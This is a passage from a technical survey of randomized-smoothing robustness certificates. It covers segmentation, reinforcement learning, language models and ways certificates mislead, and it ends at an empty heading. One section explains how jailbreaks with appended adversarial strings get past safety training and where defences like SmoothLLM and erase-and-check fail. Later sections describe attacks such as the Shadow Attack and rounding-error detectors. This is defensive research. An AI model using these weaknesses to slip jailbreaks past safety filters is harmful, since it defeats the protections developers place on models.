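The centre at x is c, and R is chosen so that the ball of radius R around c contains more than half of the outputs wherever the attacker moves x within distance ε. This requires the ball to contain slightly more than Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x, which is 84% when ε = σ. At an attacked input, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs has a centre c′. Its radius is at most R, since the ball around c also contains half. One ball holds at least half of the outputs and the other more than half, so they share a point. That point is within R of both centres, so c and c′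 are at most 2R apart.

The smallest ball can be very hard to compute. Kumar and Goldstein instead return the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound to 3R. The proof uses little more than the triangle inequality, so it covers many kinds of output. For generated images, they used a measure of visual similarity that satisfies a weaker form of the inequality, and the bound grew to 10R.

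They also certified a face detector on 50 photographs, for L2 changes of 0.1 to 0.5 with σ set to half the change. For the median photograph, the box after any such attack is guaranteed to overlap the original box by at least 80%. This task was easier than the one behind the 4.2% for YOLOv3, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The face certificate compares the box with the detector's own original box, while Chiang and colleagues required a match with the true box for every object in a cluttered scene.

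### Segmentation: two million tests at once

A segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. Each street scene in the Cityscapes dataset has about 2.1 million pixels. Treating the whole map as one label fails because a single unstable pixel changes the label. Certifying each pixel separately and taking the smallest radius fails for the same reason. Also, if each pixel's certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, about 2,100 of the 2.1 million certificates could be false.

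In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) abstain on the unstable pixels. They fix a threshold τ in advance and keep a pixel's label only if the samples show that its top-class probability exceeds τ. The remaining pixels share the radius σΦ⁻¹(τ), and no attack within that radius changes any of their labels.

To control the errors, the method computes a p-value for each pixel, which is the chance of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true probability were only τ. The Bonferroni correction accepts a pixel if its p-value is at most α/N, where N is the number of pixels. The chance of any false certificate in the image is then at most α. This holds even though the pixels share the same noisy copies, because adding error probabilities does not require independence. The Holm correction gives the same guarantee with fewer abstentions.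 It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, and accepts pixels until the first comparison fails.

Even for millions of pixels, the correction only about triples the number of copies needed to certify a unanimous pixel. Such a pixel has a p-value of τⁿ after n copies. With τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, certifying one pixel takes 25 copies, and certifying 2.1 million takes 75. With τ = 0.95, it takes 135 and 419. Fischer and colleagues used 100 copies for the lower threshold and 500 for the higher one. The table gives their results on 100 Cityscapes images. "Class overlap" averages the overlap between predicted and true regions over all classes, so small objects count as much as the road.

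| Image size given to the network | σ | L2 radius | Pixel accuracy | Class overlap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, undefended network | none | none | 96% | 0.76 | 0% |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% |
| Half | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% |
| Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% |

Shrinking the image averages neighbouring pixels and so removes much of the noise, which explains the large gap between half and full size at σ = 0.50. Certified accuracy was lower on Pascal Context, which has 59 classes, at 48% for radius 0.17 and 10% for radius 0.82. Certifying a Cityscapes image with 100 copies took 70 to 93 seconds, compared with about half a second for one ordinary run.

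The radius applies to the change in the whole image. If the attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.17 evenly over all 6.3 million colour values, each changes by less than 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 255.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) reduced the abstentions by allowing coarser labels. For example, a pixel classified sometimes as "car" and sometimes as "truck" under noise is still reliably classified as "vehicle". The method uses a first set of noisy copies to compare the average scores of each pixel's top two classes. The smaller the gap, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then runs the same tests on fresh copies, so the guarantee is unchanged. The table gives the percentage of pixels on which each method abstained, with 500 copies.

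| Dataset | Radius 0.41, fine labels only | Radius 0.41, hierarchy | Radius 0.82, fine labels only | Radius 0.82, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 12 | 9 | 39 | 28 |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 29 | 25 | 39 | 31 |
| PASCAL-Context | 30 | 26 | 59 | 55 |
| COCO-Stuff-10K | 31 | 25 | 61 | 50 |

Labeling everything "object" would avoid nearly all abstentions, so Anani and colleagues also measured how much information the labels carry. A correct fine label scores 1, and a correct label that covers G of the K fine classes scores 1 − log G/log K. The gains were small by this measure. On Cityscapes at radius 0.82, the average score rose from 0.36 to 0.40.

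### Policies: an attacker who adapts

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and collects rewards. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. An attacker who alters the observations can adapt to the agent's responses, so the ordinary proof does not apply. For example, the attacker might alter the second observation only if the noise in the first one led the agent into a bad move. The half-space argument requires the noise over the whole game to be a shifted copy of the original Gaussian, but this attack shifts the second noise vector for some values of the first and not for others.

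Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) proved in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that adapting gives the attacker no advantage in the worst case. They limited the total L2 length of all the changes in a game to a budget B. They needed to consider only deterministic attackers, because an attacker who makes random choices can do no better than one who always makes the most damaging choice. They showed that no deterministic attacker can push the probability of an event below the worst case for an attacker who uses all of B to change one number in the first observation. That attack shifts a Gaussian by B, so the agent's chance of reaching a given reward can fall no further than the usual bound allows for a single input moved by B.

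An agent that wins 95% of its rounds under noise will win at least 87% against any attack with B = 0.5σ, and at least 74% when B = σ. For games with many possible scores, Kumar and colleagues apply this limit at every score and combine the results into a bound on the average score. The certificate covers only the reward, so the attacker may still change some of the actions. The sampling runs over whole games, 10,000 for each certificate, so the agent needs only one noisy copy of each observation.

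They tested the method on two simple control tasks and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. In Pong and one control task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smoothed agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended agent got under attack. The version of Pong ended after one point, or about 100 steps, and the certificates did not scale to a full game. An attacker who changes each of T observations by ε uses a total budget of ε√T, so for a fixed total budget B, the protection per observation shrinks as the game gets longer.

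*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets the attacker change every observation by up to ε and gives guarantees for both actions and rewards. To certify an action, it smooths the agent's value function, which estimates the total reward each action will lead to. After rescaling the values to between 0 and 1, it applies the usual formula to the averages for the best and second-best actions. Knowing the earlier steps doesn't help the attacker here, because the action stays the same under every change within the radius.

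They also bound the reward in two ways. In one, they treat the noise over all H steps as a single input and the attack as a change of length at most ε√H. With 100 steps and ε = 0.05σ, the median reward under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the rewards without an attack. They hold the attacker's changes fixed while averaging over the noise, but Kumar and colleagues' theorem gives the same bound for an attacker who adapts.

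The other approach searches a tree of possible games. At each step it follows every action that a change of size ε could cause, and at the end it reports the lowest total reward it found. This works only if the game involves no chance, and the tree can grow quickly. With two possible actions at each of 20 uncertain steps, it has about a million branches.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. In Freeway the agents tolerated noise of up to σ = 1.0, while in Pong the suitable range for almost all of them was only 0.01 to 0.03. The tree search gave useful reward bounds in Pong only for small attacks. For the most robust agents, the guaranteed reward often equalled the reward measured under a real attack, so the bound could not be improved for those attack sizes.

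Later work refined the multi-step results. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the lower bound on the average reward directly by optimization. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) covers processes with a fixed number of steps in which each shift may depend on everything before it, as long as a budget limits the shifts in every possible run.

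### Language models: proofs and measured resistance

Gaussian noise can't be added to a word, so smoothing for text usually deletes, hides or replaces words or characters at random. This gives valid certificates for classifiers. In 2021 Zeng and colleagues hid random words and applied the counting argument used for deleted pixels. If each copy of a 100-word text shows 10 words, it includes none of three altered words with probability 0.73. Three substitutions can therefore change at most 27% of the votes, so a class with more than 77% keeps its majority. They certified over half of the articles in a news dataset against changes to any five words.

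Robey and colleagues proposed SmoothLLM in 2023 to defend chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. SmoothLLM targets jailbreaks that add a string of computer-generated characters to a harmful request. It changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, checks whether the model complied with each and returns a response that agrees with the majority. In their tests, it cut the success rate of the main attack of this kind to below 1% on several models of the time.

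This resistance was measured against known attacks. SmoothLLM also has a formal guarantee, but the guarantee assumes that the added string stops working once a certain number of its characters change. If random changes disable the string in 80% of copies, for example, more than half of ten copies will be safe 97% of the time. The assumption is unproven for new attacks, and a jailbreak written in ordinary sentences can still work after a few typing errors.

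Erase-and-check, another 2023 method, by Aounon Kumar and colleagues, has a narrower guarantee, but its proof is unconditional. The method erases up to d tokens (words or word fragments) from the prompt in every allowed way, runs a safety filter on each result, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter would flag a harmful request in its original form, an attacker cannot get it through by adding at most d tokens, because one of the erased versions is the original request.

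The method uses no noise or sampling. It gives no guarantee for paraphrases or for harmful requests that the filter misses, and each extra check is another chance to reject a harmless prompt. The number of checks depends heavily on where the attacker can add tokens. Covering 20 added tokens takes 21 checks if they can only come at the end, but covering just three takes about 167,000 if they can be anywhere in a 100-token prompt.

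*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) certifies generated text itself by turning it into a classification. A separate classifier, called the oracle, assigns each response to a category. The categories can be commands for a robot, "harmful" and "harmless", or groups of answers with the same meaning. The model and the oracle together form a base classifier f, so the usual certificate applies to the oracle's category. Certifying the response's true category also requires a limit on the oracle's error rate. In the simplest calculation, if the oracle labels 95% of responses "harmless" and at most 5% of all its labels are wrong, then at least 90% of responses are harmless, and the radius falls from 1.64σ to 1.28σ.

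Seferis and colleagues also show that an earlier finding, that using far fewer noisy copies reduces the certified radius only slightly, holds under weaker assumptions. They report that tests against recent jailbreak-style attacks support the approach. The certificate guarantees the majority category of the responses, but not their wording or the category of each one. If 99% of responses are harmless under noise, an attack of length σ can lower that share to 91%. A system that returned a random response would then give a harmful one up to 9% of the time, so the system has to choose its response from the majority group.

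Khilji and colleagues show that dropping responses the oracle cannot classify can invalidate the certificate. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the noisy copies, and of the remaining votes, one label gets 90% and another gets 10%. The usual formula would give a radius of 1.28σ, but it doesn't account for the attacker's ability to change which copies pass the filter. Counting the discarded copies in the total gives the two labels shares of 9% and 1%, and a valid radius of 0.49σ. Khilji and colleagues tested a filter released by other researchers and found inputs whose label changed inside the radius calculated from the surviving votes.

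Language models can also serve as ordinary classifiers of numerical data. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) used fine-tuned models with 8 billion parameters to recognize attacks on computer networks. The method adds Gaussian noise only to the 14 to 27 measurements that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. It then writes the results out as text for the model to label.

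Training on noisy data raised certified accuracy on two datasets from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%. On a third dataset, it stayed at or below 24% until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised it to 69% for one model and 76% for the other. The choice of which measurements to add noise to mattered much less, since a randomly chosen set did almost as well when the noise in training matched the noise in testing.

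Each noisy copy takes a full run of a language model, so Li used only 200 per input. This limits the certified radius to 1.83σ. The certificate also assumes that all other measurements stay fixed, but in a real network, an attacker who sends different packets also changes the timing and flow statistics computed from them.

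## From 2020: what the certificate guarantees and how it can mislead

Like Li's certificate for network traffic, every smoothing certificate depends on conditions, and researchers did not always state them. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein described certified classifiers as giving a rigorous guarantee that nobody had manipulated the input. They then obtained certificates for images they had manipulated themselves. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees less than that description suggests.

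### The guarantee in one sentence

For any fixed input x, CERTIFY has probability at most α of returning a false certificate, meaning a class A and radius R for which g assigns a different class to some input less than R from x in L2 distance.

The probability refers only to the noise that CERTIFY draws. The base classifier f and the noise level σ must be fixed beforehand, and each run of f must be independent of the others. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) gives an extreme example of a violation, in which f returns one class for its first million calls and another class ever after. Each certificate takes 100,100 calls, so the first nine would all be based on unanimous votes for a class that f later stops returning.

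The guarantee applies to g, not f. Even if f returns A on 90% of the noisy copies of x, it may return B on x itself, and a tiny change to x may alter that answer. A system that certifies g but acts on a single run of f, perhaps to save time, has no guarantee.

The guarantee also holds whether or not A is the right class. Cullen and colleagues imagine a classifier that ignores its input and returns the same class 75% of the time. It gets a certified radius of about 0.67σ everywhere, including on every image it misclassifies. Researchers can report certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but someone using the classifier on a new image has only the class and the radius.

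### Forced abstention

An attacker who stays inside the certified ball can still make PREDICT abstain. For example, if A has 90% of the vote at x, an attack of length σ can lower that share to 61%, and PREDICT with 100 noisy copies would then abstain about 87% of the time. With 10,000 copies it would almost always answer, but an attacker who moved slightly further could bring A's share close enough to 50% to make it abstain again.

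The problem is larger for a system that certifies each input as it arrives and rejects those with a radius below a required size ε. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, note that a failed check carries no guarantee and that an attacker can use such failures to make a model less useful. The slope bound from 2019 implies that moving an input by some distance reduces σΦ⁻¹(p_A) by at most that distance, so an image with a radius of at least 2ε is safe from both a wrong answer and a forced rejection under attacks of size up to ε. Certified accuracy at radius ε counts many images that an attacker could get rejected.

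Whether this matters depends on what happens after an abstention. If a person looks at the image, the attacker has wasted some of that person's time. But a self-driving car that abstains on a stop sign still has to either stop or keep driving.

### Ten thousand certificates

The failure probability α applies to each input separately. With the usual α of 0.001, up to ten certificates can be false on average when certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The actual number is probably lower, because an overestimate of p_A makes a certificate false only if the smoothed classifier predicts a different class for some input inside the enlarged radius. True radii are often larger than the formula gives.

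Someone who needs all 10,000 certificates to be correct with 99.9% confidence can divide α by 10,000. With 100,000 noisy copies, this lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. Researchers rarely make this correction, since a few false certificates would hardly change the reported accuracy. The correction matters more when each certificate supports a separate decision.

A program can save time by drawing 100,000 noise vectors once and adding the same ones to every image. Voráček and Hein point out that each certificate's guarantee still holds, but failures on different images are no longer independent. In the most extreme case the guarantee allows, there would be a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 certificates are false, and otherwise all would be correct, so the average number of false certificates would still be ten.

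### Large changes with certificates of their own

A certificate covers only changes that are small in its own norm. Brightening every entry of an ImageNet image by ten levels out of 255 is barely noticeable, but the change has an L2 length of about 15, and even a unanimous vote with σ = 1 certifies a radius of less than 4.

Ghiasi and colleagues designed the Shadow Attack to find changes like this, which are large in L2 but look natural. It searches for a change δ that makes f return a chosen wrong class on as many noisy copies as possible. Three penalties replace the usual limit on the length of δ. One keeps δ smooth, so it resembles a soft shadow more than static. Another limits the average change in each colour channel. The third keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar, so parts of the picture become lighter or darker without changing colour.

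The search averages the error over 400 noisy copies at each of its 300 steps. This pushes the image well inside the region of the wrong class, where the noisy copies get the same label, so CERTIFY returns a large radius. On images where the smoothed classifier did not abstain, the attack always succeeded. A simpler version that made the same change to all three colours succeeded 98.5% of the time. In one example, a slightly shaded photograph of a black swan was certified as a hook.

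The table compares the average certified radii of ordinary images and attacked ones.

| Dataset | σ | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Attacked images had larger radii on average than genuine ones on CIFAR-10, but clearly smaller radii on ImageNet at σ = 0.50 and 1.00. Ghiasi and colleagues nevertheless write that attacked images had larger average radii for the various models and noise levels. Their ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii. A large radius does not show that an image is genuine. On CIFAR-10, a filter that accepted only images with large radii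 would have favoured the attacked ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues say that none of these certificates is false. Balls certified for different classes cannot overlap, so the attack must have moved each image by at least the sum of its old and new radii. For CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.50, this sum averages about 1.1, far beyond the original certified radius.

### Some classes lose more than others

Certified accuracy is an average over all classes, but smoothing does not affect them equally. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trace this to the shape of the region where f returns each class. Suppose inputs have two entries and f returns A when both are positive, so A's region is a right-angled corner. At the tip of the corner, only a quarter of the noisy copies fall in the region, so g returns the other class. Along the diagonal into the region, g returns A only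 beyond a distance of 0.77σ from the tip. Smoothing therefore rounds off the corner, and doubling σ doubles this distance. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that, with two classes, any region that fits inside a cone narrower than a half-space shrinks in this way.

A region of limited size can vanish altogether. If A's region is a ball of radius r in d dimensions and there are c classes, they prove that g never returns A once

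$$\sigma>r\sqrt{\frac{c}{d}} .$$

All images with values between 0 and 1 lie in a ball of radius √d/2. With two classes, if the region where f returns one class fits inside that ball, the smoothed classifier never returns that class once σ exceeds 0.71, whatever the size of the image. The true threshold is close to 0.5, because Gaussian noise in high dimension nearly always has a length close to σ√d. The smoothed classifier can return a class under heavier noise only if f also returns it far outside the range of real images, which training on noisy images encourages.

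Mohapatra and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the same noise they used for smoothing. The table gives the accuracy of g, in percent, on the worst and best of the ten classes.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 33.8 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 39.5 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 52.0 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 47.8 |

Cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. At σ = 1.00, training on ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class from 22% to 28%, but with 50 copies it fell to 3%. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that training noise should be adapted to the shape of the data and that users should avoid large values of σ.

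Part of the gap has other causes. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network without smoothing already ranged from 78% to 96% across classes. Noise also erases the fine detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the experiments do not separate that loss from the effect of geometry. Whatever the cause, the effect on the people or objects in the worst class is the same. Súkeník and colleagues call the gap a serious fairness issue that researchers have to deal with before smoothing is fully usable in practice.

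### Certificates as a guide for attackers

An attacker who knows the published radius can skip everything within that distance of the image, since no adversarial example lies there. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) builds an attack on this fact. The attack starts at the original image and follows the direction that most quickly narrows the gap between the top two vote shares. It jumps just past the edge of the certified ball, where ordinary attacks would take many small steps, and repeats the process from the new point.

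Once the attacker reaches an image that is classified differently, they use that image's certificate as well. If the new image has a certified radius of 0.3, the attacker can move it nearly 0.3 back towards the original and know that it is still misclassified. Repeating this makes the overall change smaller and harder to notice.

The next table compares this attack with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the gradient in small steps. The median size is calculated over successful attacks only. The excess is how far the adversarial examples typically lay beyond the certified radius.

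| Dataset and σ | Attack | Success | Median L2 size | Excess | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | uses certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | standard | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | uses certificates | 96% | 1.26 | 56% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | standard | 99% | 1.46 | 77% | 2.15 |
| ImageNet, 0.5 | uses certificates | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 |
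| ImageNet, 0.5 | standard | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | uses certificates | 52% | 1.43 | 157% | 5.21 |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | standard | 91% | 3.42 | 188% | 50.49 |

On CIFAR-10, using the certificates made the attack faster and its changes to the images about a tenth smaller. The ImageNet medians overstate the benefit because the new attack succeeded on far fewer images, which were probably easier to attack. At σ = 1.0, the advantage is smaller when measured by the excess, which accounts for each image's certified radius.

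Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep both certificates and vote shares confidential, since anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate the radius. This protects only against an attacker who lacks access to the network. Under the usual threat model, the attacker can compute the certificates, so publishing them reveals nothing new. The attack also does not invalidate any certificate, because all the adversarial examples it finds lie outside the certified balls.

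### Is certification worth having?

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. A radius measures the distance to the nearest change of class. It does not show whether the class is right or whether someone has already altered the image. They say the only reliable information a user gets is the absence of a certificate. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections. Their proposals include tests on more realistic data, practical comparisons of computing requirements, and shared, audited code like the existing libraries for differential privacy.

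Mangal and colleagues defend certification while conceding that its practical impact is unclear and few organisations use it. They call robustness to small Lp changes a "minimal requirement" for using models where security matters. Such robustness is not sufficient, but a classifier that fails when pixels change imperceptibly is unfit for these uses. They would like to certify all changes that preserve an image's meaning, but nobody can define that set formally. If a second network judged whether two images mean the same thing, an attacker could fool both. Methods for Lp norms can also be extended to other changes, such as rotations, by applying them to the few numbers that describe the change.

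Their main argument is that certification ends the contest between new attacks and new defences, and they prove two results to make this precise. The first gives conditions under which certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. Inputs with different true classes must lie at least 2ε apart, and no such attack may change an input's true class. The second result is that if the system receives an input with a certificate of radius ε, its prediction is the same as for the original input, even if an attacker altered it by up to ε.

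This second theorem concludes that a certified input "is not an adversarial example". That is consistent with Cullen and colleagues, despite appearing to contradict them, because the two groups make different assumptions about the attacker. Suppose the system requires a radius of 0.5, and an attacker moves a photograph of a cat by 1.2, to a point that g classifies as a dog with radius 0.6. Mangal and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model because it moves the image by more than 0.5. Cullen and colleagues don't assume such a limit, so they count it as a certificate on an attacked image. Both groups agree that the guarantee holds against an attacker known to stay within the bound.

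The two sides disagree about whether such an attacker is a useful assumption and about what people do with an incomplete guarantee. Mangal and colleagues treat a proof against small changes as progress towards broader safety, while Cullen and colleagues fear that it will displace other safeguards. Neither paper measures how companies and users behave when they have such a proof.

Mangal and colleagues' defence of certification also supports smoothing only in part. They consider sampling too slow to certify inputs as they arrive, and favour networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant.

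### Rounding errors

The certificates discussed so far in this section are all correct as stated. But a certificate can be false because the program that computes it does not follow the theorem exactly.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits. When a program adds noise to a pixel, it rounds the result, and the last digits can retain a trace of the original value. Voráček and Hein built a classifier that detects this trace. It takes a noisy pixel value y, subtracts a chosen value a, adds a back and checks whether the result is exactly y. In exact arithmetic, the check always succeeds. On a computer, it almost always succeeds if y came from adding noise to a, but often fails if y came from another value.

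They tried this with a = 210/255, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies. At a, every copy passed, and the Clopper-Pearson bound gave a certified radius of 1.9. (A looser bound, used to keep their program short, gave 1.26.) At 0, which is 0.82 away from a and well inside the certified radius, only 46% passed, so the majority vote was different.

The effect is much stronger for images, because the classifier can check every entry. For most brightness values, Voráček and Hein found another value within two levels such that at least 1% of noisy values could not have come from both. If half of the 3,072 entries in a CIFAR-10 image differ in this way, the chance that a noisy copy could have come from either image is at most 0.99 to the power 1,536, or about two in ten million. The proof of the certificate relies on a large overlap between the noise around nearby images, and here there is almost none.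 With σ = 1, their classifier received a certificate of 3.81 on each test image. But brightening 512 random entries by one level each, an L2 change of less than 0.09, cut the vote from about 100% to at most 20%.

They warn that a dishonest company could exploit this. If it knew which test images a regulator would use, it could add such a detector to an ordinary network and obtain large certificates on those images. They compare this to carmakers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

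The fix is to round each noisy image to whole brightness levels before passing it to f. Rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies, and it removes the trace in the last digits. The program calculates the probability of each whole number in advance with high precision and picks among them using random 64-bit integers. It does this rather than add Gaussian noise and round the result because the software that generates Gaussian noise has rounding errors of its own. For 100,000 copies of an ImageNet image, the chance that even one sampled value is wrong is less than four in a million.

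The repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds per CIFAR-10 image when it reused noise, against 9.82 for the ordinary one. Drawing new noise for each image raised the time to 31.7 seconds. On the ordinary networks that Voráček and Hein tested, the repair changed certified accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They therefore found no sign that rounding had inflated earlier results, though they stress that the lack of a counterexample is not proof. A separate 2022 paper by Jiankai Jin and colleagues attacked certified networks through rounding errors and also found indications of false certificates.

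### Tampered randomness

CERTIFY's guarantee also depends on the random-number generator working correctly. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 but the program assumes 0.5, the noisy copies are easier for f to classify, and the formula multiplies the result by a σ that is twice the true value.

In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) studied attackers who can tamper with the random number generator. Replacing the Gaussian noise with noise of another shape distorted the certificates but was fairly easy to detect. A subtler attack, which altered only one of every 64 bits the generator produced, could overstate or understate a classifier's robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency. Dahiya and colleagues want those tests updated for machine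 learning, where people rarely check that their noise is Gaussian.

### Votes counted only among retained samples

Some systems discard noisy copies on which f has low confidence and count votes only among the rest. This makes the vote look more decisive, but putting the resulting vote shares into the Gaussian formula can give a false certificate. In September 2026, Khilji and colleagues gave a counterexample in which the input is a single number and σ = 1.

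Their classifier returns class 0 for negative numbers and class 1 for positive ones, and it becomes more confident further from zero. The filter keeps a noisy copy only if the classifier's confidence is above 90%, which happens below −1 and above 1. Take the input x = −0.1. A noisy copy falls below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9), or 18.4%, and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1), or 13.6%. The filter discards the other 68%. Class 0 therefore gets

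$$\frac{0.184}{0.184+0.136}\approx 57.6\%$$

of the retained votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576), or 0.19. But the set-up is symmetric about zero, so the two classes tie at 0 and class 1 wins at every positive input. The label changes at a distance of only 0.10.

The half-space argument limits how fast the probability of a fixed event, such as "the copy is below −1", can change as the input moves. This limit does not carry over to the share among retained copies, because that share is a ratio of two probabilities and its denominator also changes. The error can be much larger than in this example. If the filter keeps only copies below −3 or above 3, the winning class gets 90% of the retained votes at an input about 0.33 from the boundary, and the formula gives a radius of 1.28. Khilji and colleagues prove that the retained shares and σ do not guarantee any positive radius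 unless something is known about the filter. One safe case is a filter that keeps a convex set, such as all points inside a box.

Their valid replacement keeps the same predictions but divides by all the noisy copies, including the discarded ones. Let s_A be the probability that a copy passes the filter and gets class A, and s_B the same for the runner-up. The certified radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_A)-\Phi^{-1}(s_B)\Big).$$

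In the example, this is ½(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.10, which is exactly the distance to the boundary. Neither probability needs to exceed one half. With a finite sample, the program uses a lower bound for s_A and an upper bound for s_B. It doesn't need to run f any more times, because it has already classified the discarded copies.

Khilji and colleagues applied this to the released image code of AuditVotes, a smoothing method by Lai and colleagues that uses such a confidence filter. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the calculation based on retained votes gave a certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5, while the valid calculation gave 32.0%. Ordinary smoothing with the same network and no filter gave 39.2%, so the filter reduced the valid certified accuracy. They confirmed label changes inside the claimed radii for twelve of 128 images chosen without looking at the network's output.

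## 2019 to 2026: smoothing compared with deterministic certification

In 2019 Cohen and colleagues doubted that anyone could compute much about the decision boundaries of a large, expressive network. Smoothing avoids the need to do so by counting votes, but it takes thousands of runs per input and has a small chance of error. Deterministic certification has neither drawback because it computes a radius from the network's weights. By 2026 it worked on ImageNet with networks of up to two billion parameters, but it still certified far fewer images there against L2 changes than smoothing did.

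### Carrying bounds through the layers

Bound propagation starts from the set of allowed inputs and works out, layer by layer, which values each unit of the network could take. The simplest form, interval bound propagation, keeps a lowest and a highest value for every unit. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b + 1, and the attacker can set a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The unit's value then lies between 0.9 and 1.9, and the next layer starts from that range. If the predicted class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

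Ranges don't record how units depend on one another. If two units both equal a, their difference is always zero, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Convex relaxation keeps more of this information by bounding units with linear functions instead of single numbers, but it takes more computation. Cullen and colleagues note that both methods need an extra term in the training loss to keep the bounds tight, and that their time and memory requirements rule out complex architectures and high-dimensional data. A solver can also split the problem into cases until it finds either a proof or an adversarial example. This exact problem is NP-complete, as Mangal and colleagues point out, so such solvers have difficulty with modern networks.

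### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The other family limits how fast the network's scores can change. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, moving the input by a distance ‖δ‖ moves its list of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls as much as the other rises, and even then it shrinks by at most √2 L‖δ‖. With s_A and s_B as the two highest scores, the certified L2 radius is therefore

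$$R=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

For L = 1 and scores of 2.1 and 1.6, this gives 0.5/1.41, or about 0.35. A single forward pass produces both scores, so no sampling is needed. A large gap guarantees little if L is large or unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image for which an ordinary 56-layer network has a gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 closes that gap. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 around the same image.

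Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on L, but overestimates compound. If the estimate is 10% too high in each of ten layers, the bound is 2.6 times too high and the radius shrinks by the same factor. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. They can penalize departures from orthogonality during training, which makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal, or compute each matrix from free parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal one. For the activation, they often sort pairs of values, which also preserves length.

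These constraints exclude some useful components, such as attention, the central operation of transformers. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by weights computed from that same input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### 2019: smoothing takes the lead

The strongest deterministic method that Cohen and colleagues compared with smoothing on CIFAR-10 was a 2018 method by Wong and colleagues, which trains a network against bounds from a convex relaxation. Its largest released model was a small residual network. A smoothed 110-layer network certified more images than Wong's method at every radius, whichever settings that method used. A smoothed network with the same small architecture also certified more images, except at the smallest radii.

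Network size therefore explained only part of smoothing's advantage. Wong and colleagues had reported that their training tends to set many of a network's filters to zero, and Cohen and colleagues attributed that method's weaker results to this. Smoothing does not constrain f in this way. No deterministic method had produced a certificate on ImageNet, so no comparison was possible there.

### 2023: deterministic certificates reach ImageNet

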